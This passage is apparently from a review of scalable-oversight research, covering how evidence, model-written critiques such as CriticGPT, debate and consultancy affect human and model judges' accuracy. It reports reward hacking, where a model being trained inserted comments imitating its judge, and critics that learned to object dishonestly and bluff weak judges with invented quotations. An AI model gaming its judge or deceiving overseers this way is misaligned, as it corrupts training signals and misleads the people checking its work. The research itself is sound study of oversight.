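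*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the trade-off between accuracy and time. Participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. Some participants got the whole article, some got the three most relevant paragraphs, and some got a model's explanation. Participants with the paragraphs checked faster than those with the full article, and their accuracy was comparable. Those with explanations were also fast, but they missed more errors. This was a hard test for explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The full article may still be better for complicated answers, because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

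People seem to value evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people a model's verdicts on claims, with the source documents one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, though they used them less when they also had an explanation. Links to outside pages may get much less attention. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the listed sources only 22–28% of the time. People still over-relied less on the answers with sources, perhaps because the sources looked credible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

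The order in which people see answers and evidence may matter too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's answer first and then compared it with other sources mostly looked for agreement with the chatbot. One of Bowman and colleagues' participants avoided this by asking the model for separate facts and definitions before asking it the whole question.

Offering several answers instead of one doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also gave people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each and no confidence scores. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers caution that they didn't design these comparisons to show cause and effect. On some questions the assistant also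 lacked the web search that Sonnet had when working alone, so its advice may have been worse than Sonnet's own answers.

### When judges improve

Jain and colleagues got their best overall result, 91.3%, by sending the doubtful sentences to people who saw search results and quotes. The result with unaided judges was 89.3%. Some of the gain may come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this experiment.

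A later round of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, unaided judges were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing those sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and showing them quotes raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them the model's full output with its confidence score now lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%.

Paying judges for accuracy had a similar effect. When judges could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right, unaided judges did better on the sentences the model got wrong, and the advantage of quotes shrank to 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdict.

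Every kind of help, including quotes, also made these judges slower. The quotes may have mostly given them the results of a good search that a practised or motivated judge can do alone. A judge who couldn't understand the sources would need a different kind of help, however much practice they had.

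## Showing the judge critiques

A *critique* is a written statement of a specific flaw in an output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer security. Someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", so it would also open /safedir-old/passwords. A judge could easily miss this mistake, but once a critic model has pointed out that a similarly named folder would get through, anyone who reads code can confirm it in a minute.

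Critiques and verdicts can both be wrong, but a critique makes a narrower claim, so the judge has only one thing to check.

Showing the judge a critique helps only if checking the flaw it points out is easier than judging the whole output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a plan to solve climate change as an example where it might not be. Judging the plan may raise hard economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

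### Critics that imitate people

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story described a quiet king who did all the work himself, and only its last words showed that it was about the video game Minecraft. A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

Labelers wrote about 15,000 critiques of such summaries for training. A single model then learned to write summaries, predict whether a labeler would find any flaw in one, write critiques, and predict whether a labeler would find a critique helpful. It learned all four tasks by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

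In the main experiment, labelers read a summary of a long passage and tried to list every flaw, with no time limit. In half the conditions they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. Some summaries came from the model and some from labelers doing their best. Others came from labelers who planted a hard-to-spot flaw and later checked whether anyone had found it.

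Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws overall. The first two rows of the table cover summaries written by the model, and the other three cover the deliberately misleading ones.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which the labeler found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
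| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence, because someone who sees eight critiques might accept bad ones, which would also raise the number of "flaws" found. The paper describes the improvement as 50%, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of about two thirds. Each figure is uncertain by about 5 points. More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. The share of valid critiques hardly changed while the total rose, so the labelers also submitted more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

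Most of the additional flaws were minor and usually concerned something the summary had left out, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws. In an earlier version of the experiment, labelers spent just over six minutes on a summary whether they had no help or eight critiques. Adding supporting quotes to the critiques saved them a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws.

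The critic was trained to imitate the same group of labelers it was now helping, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that none of them would have raised. It therefore seems to have helped mostly by pointing out flaws that the labelers could have found with more care. This fits the third cause of bad judgments, where the judge misses a flaw they could understand.

Labelers agreed about which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. This is some evidence against the idea that critiques are easy to check, but people can agree that a flaw exists and still disagree about how much it matters.

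### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

A critic is of no use against flaws that it doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether a model that can tell that an answer is bad can also explain why. They compared three abilities by how good an answer each one produces:

- *Generation*: the model writes one answer.
- *Discrimination*: the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
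- *Critique*: the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid critique.

Suppose people compare the kept answer with the first of the two. A perfect chooser keeps the first answer half the time, which counts as half a win, and otherwise keeps a better one, so its win rate is 75%. Choosing at random gives 50%. If discrimination scores higher than critique, the model's ratings contain useful information that its critiques leave out. This difference is the *discriminator-critique gap*.

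For the summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same size as the models got larger. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. Their ability to discriminate also improved, and critique showed no clear trend of catching up. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques.

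Part of the gap may have less worrying explanations. For example, a model might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws, and give the summary a low rating without detecting any particular flaw. The gap also varied by task. It was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for six-digit addition and reading comprehension, which means critiques led to better choices than ratings did on those two tasks. In all three of these artificial tasks, a program checked whether each critique was correct, which gave the critique method information that the discriminator didn't have.

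McAleese and colleagues later trained models, called discriminators, to detect whether someone had added a bug to a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a discriminator's score doesn't reliably measure everything a model could point out.

The gap matters for training because a policy might write bad answers whose flaws no critic can explain, and judges would keep approving them even with a critic's help.

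A discriminator learns from people's labels, so a policy trained on its ratings, without critiques, can keep flaws that labelers miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. Labelers would mark code containing it as good, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic could still describe the hole, because people could confirm it after reading the description.

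### Planting bugs to train a critic

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic with RLHF instead of imitation. They worked with real programming requests to ChatGPT and called the result CriticGPT. The difficulty with training a critic this way is that a judge who can't find the bugs in some code also can't tell whether a critique has missed one. So they paid people to plant bugs:

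1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares three critiques by models with their own description of the bug. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it includes the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
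3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning shifts the critic, a version of GPT-4, toward critiques that the reward model scores highly.

These are the usual steps of RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. The contractors rate the critiques without a model's help, so CriticGPT is an assistant trained on unaided feedback, and a judge who uses it is at depth 1. But unlike ordinary judges, the contractors planted the bug, so they know at least one thing a good critique has to include. Contractors agreed with one another more often about critiques of code with a planted bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

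McAleese and colleagues estimate that a critic without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as the trained critic.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search that needs no further training. The critic writes 28 candidate critiques of the same code, in a format that forces it to quote suspicious lines and comment on them. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

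reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where a larger λ favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a score of 1.5 and quotes two passages, and another has a score of 1.0 and quotes five. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the search picks the shorter critique. With λ at 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.5, and it picks the longer one.

It isn't obvious which setting is best for RLHF, and a small model of the judge's choice helps explain why. Suppose one of two answers has a serious flaw and the other has none. The critic points out the real flaw with probability t and invents a serious flaw in the good answer with probability f. A judge who believes every critique, and tosses a coin when both answers or neither have been criticized, picks the good answer with probability

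½ + (t − f)/2

A cautious critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.5 gives this trusting judge 65% accuracy, while a more aggressive one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.8 gives only 55%. If the judge instead checks each critique, accepting all the real flaws and rejecting four fifths of the invented ones, the effective values of f fall to 0.1 and 0.16. Accuracy then rises to 85% with the cautious critic and 87% with the aggressive one, so the aggressive critic becomes the better of the two.

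McAleese and colleagues say they don't know the best balance. Finding it would mean collecting a separate set of RLHF data for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

The judge's time matters as well. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a newer OpenAI reviewer that comments on programmers' proposed changes. They want its comments to maximize

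P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it is at least 21% likely to be correct. If the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the comment has to be at least 94% likely to be correct. So the reviewer should mostly leave out small complaints, even accurate ones.

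Trębacz and colleagues accept that their reviewer misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They recommend the opposite for automatic checks during training, where more false alarms are acceptable. Both kinds of error matter for a critic that helps human judges produce training data. Bugs it misses end up in the data, and its false alarms take up the judges' time and can lead to wrong labels.

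### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural mistakes by ChatGPT that a person had caught during ordinary data collection. The human reviewers came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and usually spent about 50 minutes on each review.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural mistakes and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did. The researchers think people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries, so CriticGPT was probably supplying knowledge they lacked as well as details they missed.

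Neither set of bugs fully represents what a judge will face. The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than natural ones. Somebody had already noticed every bug in the natural set, so it leaves out the errors judges most need help with.

People reviewing code with CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and other contractors preferred them 60% of the time. The teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided people. Reviewers often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so the model did most of the searching and the person did most of the checking, as critiques are meant to allow.

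The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

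The 24% and 6% figures cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a bad answer. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Suppose the critic reported problems in a quarter of all answers, including every answer that an unaided second contractor would have marked down. Then 24% of the answers with reported problems (6% divided by one quarter) would get a low rating even if nobody read the critiques. The critic would be useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but its critiques would have added nothing to the contractors' judgment.

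The contractors who saw critiques may also have accepted some critiques of problems that didn't exist. A fairer test would use only answers where the critic reported a problem, show the critiques to a random half of the contractors, and have experts decide which answers were really bad.

McAleese and colleagues list several other limits. The programs were short, and each bug could usually be located in one place, whereas real bugs may be spread over many lines or files. Even after training, CriticGPT invented problems quite often. The researchers didn't train a policy on judgments made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases. CriticGPT is also only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and they don't know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work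 there.

OpenAI announced the results in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) and said it was starting to build such critics into its RLHF labeling. It also cautioned that some tasks may be so complex that even an expert with a model's help can't evaluate them.

### Choosing between two answers

In most of these experiments, people listed flaws. In RLHF, they usually choose between two outputs, and the evidence that critiques help with this is much weaker.

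Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons but later abandoned them. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer and tested whether critiques helped one person reach it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been due to chance.

McAleese and colleagues used a better standard of correctness. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at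 each critique.

Pointing out any real flaw, even a small one, improves a list of flaws, but it may not help the judge choose between two answers. If both have several small flaws, the critic has to find the flaw that decides which answer is better. Human-written critiques succeeded, which suggests that the method can work for comparisons when the critiques are good enough. Both tests used models that are now very old, so a current critic might well pass them.

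### Reviewing code at work

Programmers routinely review one another's changes before accepting them, and many now use a model's critiques to do so. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had added problems to each program, from misleading documentation to logic errors. Some reviewers started without a review, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with an ideal review that listed every added problem. The researchers presented the ideal review as a model's work.

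Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. Those who had its review found more minor problems than reviewers who worked alone, but no more serious ones. They focused on the places the review mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. Even the ideal review saved no time, because developers still had to understand and check each comment.

This result is less favorable than the CriticGPT results, but GPT-4 had no special training as a critic here and received only a one-line request for a detailed review. The more important finding may be that pointing the judge to one flaw can distract them from another they would have found alone. In the model of the judge's choice above, a critique that misses a flaw leaves the judge no worse off than before, which may be too optimistic.

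That risk would be larger if models and people tend to notice different problems, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 proposed changes that people had already reviewed. It made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many issues that they hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Someone using both lists would find more real issues than with either alone, but would have to discard more than half of ChatGPT's additions.

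If judges see the critique only after forming a first opinion, they might still search for problems on their own. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at a Swedish software company, one that showed a model's review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred getting the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool led to better reviews.

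Results from everyday use are mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes. Developers in the study acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer on average to close.

OpenAI's newer reviewer gets better results by examining the whole project and running code, which CriticGPT couldn't do. Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped a model catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. At OpenAI, programmers change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though this figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

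The figure was 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's coding model and 53% for code written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in the model's code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computation. The reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share some blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far.

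### People who write the critiques

The roles can also be reversed, with a person criticizing a model's work and the model correcting it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li et al., 2026) used this arrangement to collect detailed descriptions of about 4,000 videos. People first labeled features that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake. A model wrote a caption from these labels, a trained annotator explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and the model rewrote the caption. They repeated this until the caption was accurate, which took one round for 95% of captions.

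Annotators spent about 15 minutes on each video, as long as untrained workers needed to write captions from scratch, but the annotators' captions were 3.7 times as long and much more accurate. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the annotators also had detailed guidelines and practice that the untrained workers lacked.

Every correction produces a preference pair, in which the new caption is preferred to the old one, and a critique that explains the difference. Cen and colleagues trained an open model on this data. To test how much the quality of the critiques mattered, they had another model damage the human critiques in three ways. The table shows how often the trained model gave the corrected caption a higher score than the original (chance is 50%), and how closely its own captions matched the wording of reference captions.

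| Critiques used in training | Picked the corrected caption | Caption score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second person's check | 89.8% | 18.2 |
| Human, before that check | 73.1% | 14.8 |
| Corrections removed, so that only the error is named | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| Some errors left out | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| Some points replaced with false ones | 47.1% | 12.1 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 12.7 |

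False points did more damage than missing ones, which suggests that invented flaws are the worse problem in training. But the comparison isn't quite even, because changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white" both adds a false correction and removes the right one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques did poorly even though it could watch the videos, so in 2026 Cen and colleagues still relied on people to find the mistakes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and the caption score somewhat favors the human critiques because the reference captions came from the same process. Human expertise was also expensive, since a new annotator needed six weeks to three months of paid training. The researchers suggest that stronger critic models could shorten the training by helping annotators learn.

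## Letting models argue both sides before the judge

A critique can sound convincing and still be false. Suppose a critic tells the judge that a function crashes on empty input. A judge who doesn't know the programming language well may not see that this is wrong, but a second model could point to the line that handles empty input. The judge would then only have to read that line.

In the earlier model of the judge's choice, a critic points out the real flaw with probability t and invents a flaw in the good answer with probability f. Now let a second model reply to every critique. Suppose its reply persuades a trusting judge to drop an invented flaw with probability d and a real flaw with probability e. The judge then picks the good answer with probability

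½ + (t(1 − e) − f(1 − d))/2

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the judge was right 65% of the time without replies. If replies defeat 80% of invented flaws and 10% of real ones (d = 0.8, e = 0.1), accuracy rises to 81%. If they defeat half of each, accuracy falls to 57.5%. With this critic, replies help only if they defeat invented flaws more than 1.6 times as often as real ones.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a zero-sum game called *debate*. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy won. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, training should discourage false statements, because the opponent has the same knowledge and is rewarded for exposing them.

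"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only Alice's objection would have wrongly ruled out Bali. The judge also doesn't need a full comparison of the two places, because the debaters go straight to the point they think is decisive.

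Debate can also reduce a question too large to check to one that is easy to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. She then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can foresee this, so her best move is to give the right count at the start.

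In the analogy with complexity theory, each further statement adds a "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But in practice, human judges may believe whatever fits their existing opinions, or a debater may build an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw even the opponent can't locate.

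The paper's only experiment tested programs on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and the debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance.

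In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so they test whether a judge can identify the right answer, but not whether a model would give it if no answer were assigned.

### Arguments about a text the judge can read

The simplest version shows the judge one argument for each answer, an arrangement that Recchia and colleagues also tested. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 experienced writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The writers supported each argument with up to three short excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to consult a story and choose between two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best with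 the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments had no clear effect.

The writers hadn't responded to one another, so a false argument could go unanswered. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counterarguments and gave 16 of their better judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Encouraging judges to skip questions when unsure didn't make the arguments useful either.

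Jain and colleagues' judges, who could search the web, likewise gained more from selected quotes than from two opposing model outputs. Judges who can consult the evidence themselves seem to benefit more from being shown the right passage than from reading arguments about it.

### Arguments about a text the judge can't read

Debate did much better once researchers hid the story from the judge. They also compared it with *consultancy* instead of with a judge who hears no arguments. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but doesn't know whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because a model that learns to sound truthful may argue just as well for a false answer. According to *Human-LLM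 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge, although real models are usually right more than half the time.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge reported a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

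In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The judges were people who had passed a training phase. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Who argued | No arguments | One persuader | Debate |
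|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 10-point advantage with human debaters is only modest evidence by itself. Its p-value was 0.04, and Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June. The GPT-4-Turbo result is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

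Debate probably showed no advantage with GPT-4 because the model was bad at lying. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to show that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed something useful in the story.

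Khan and colleagues also examined what happens as models get more persuasive. They gave each debater separate ratings, similar to chess ratings, for arguing right and wrong answers. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, so a model judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters. It was less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The debate result is encouraging because training would push models to be more persuasive.

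The advantage may partly come from models' existing training in honesty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. The study used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure the judges' accuracy. If belief itself makes a debater more persuasive, the advantage would favor the wrong answer whenever the model is mistaken.

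### How much depends on the hidden text

A judge who can't read the story gains from almost any genuine excerpt. Debate might therefore help mainly by giving the judge evidence, and evidence matters less when the judge has all the facts but can't reason well enough about them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, with models as judges. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, while the other six, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, gave the judge all the information.

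Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but it did not always beat an unaided judge. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, and made no clear difference to another. It hurt the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. So most of the benefit over judging alone seems to depend on text being hidden from the judge.

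Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges in consultancy found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. Because the model was usually right, the improvement on wrong choices has to be more than five times the loss on right ones for overall accuracy to rise. Overall accuracy didn't rise in these experiments, and for some judges it fell.

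The judge's accuracy may be the wrong measure here. A judge who approves every answer from this model is right 84% of the time, but the model can't learn which answers are wrong because all of them get the same reward. A judge who rejects some right answers can provide a better training signal, as long as they reject wrong answers at a higher rate.

### Human judges with nothing hidden

Two later studies tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject many already had firm opinions on. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

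In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 non-experts about little-known facts in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose an answer, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

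Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate is probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group started below chance. Guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final nine-point difference could be due to chance.

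Another group in the same study provides better support, although its gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, and didn't improve further after discussion with other participants. Debate can therefore probably help people without a hidden text, but these judges were still wrong more than a third of the time. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance.

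### Training models to debate

The debaters in these studies were not trained to debate, but the original argument is about what training would reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) isolates the effect of training. In one test, the judge read one independently written argument for each answer, and the only difference was whether the models had been trained to win debates or to persuade as consultants. Judges were more accurate with the models trained on debate. Training against an opponent apparently teaches a model to write arguments that are more useful to a judge.

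In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model being trained learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs. The judge's verdicts got worse, and eventually the solutions did too.

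The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

However, the critic wasn't honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. Without a length limit, it won almost every exchange through length alone, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

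### What a reply adds to a critique

Most of these experiments compare debate with a single persuader or with no help. Beating a single critique is a harder test for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems and argue for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Unlike the consultants in earlier studies, the solver always defended its own answer.

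In three of five pairings of models, judges did better when they heard a critic as well as the solver, mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of checking the claims. Five pairings are too few to establish that these conditions caused the improvement, since the successful pairings also had the most capable models.

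Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, made no measurable difference. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that three rounds worked no better than one.

In the 2026 mathematics experiment, letting the solver reply added nothing with the normal judge, but it helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff this weaker judge by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched its level with the normal judge and one critique.

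This fits the formula for replies. A judge who can check objections has already rejected most of the invented ones, so a reply has little left to correct. A reply helps more when the critic bluffs and the judge can't find the relevant line alone, if the reply points to something the judge can verify. Even then, the solver learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic as well as give the judge information.

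These comparisons of one critique with a longer exchange all used models as judges. In the closest test with people, by Parrish and colleagues, counterarguments didn't help, but the judges could look things up in the story. Researchers still need to directly test the case where replies should matter most, in which a person faces a bluffing critic and can't check its claims alone.

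## Telling better judgment from greater confidence

An assistant can raise judges' scores without improving their judgment, because the judges may just start agreeing with it. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of judges answers the same questions alone, and a similar group answers them with the assistant's help.

| Questions | Right without help | Right with help | Right if judges always agree with the assistant |
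|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the assistant got right | 50 | 76 | 80 |
| 20 that the assistant got wrong | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| All 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

The help raises the judges' score by 20 points, to 80. But someone who accepted every answer without reading the question would also score 80, which is the *deference baseline*. Judges contribute mainly by correcting the assistant's mistakes, and they now answer correctly only 4 of the questions it gets wrong, compared with 10 when they worked alone.

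*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the share of questions that the judge gets right and the model gets wrong the *opportunity*. In the example, assistance raised the judges' own score but lowered the system's best possible score, the one a perfect router would reach, from 90 to 84.

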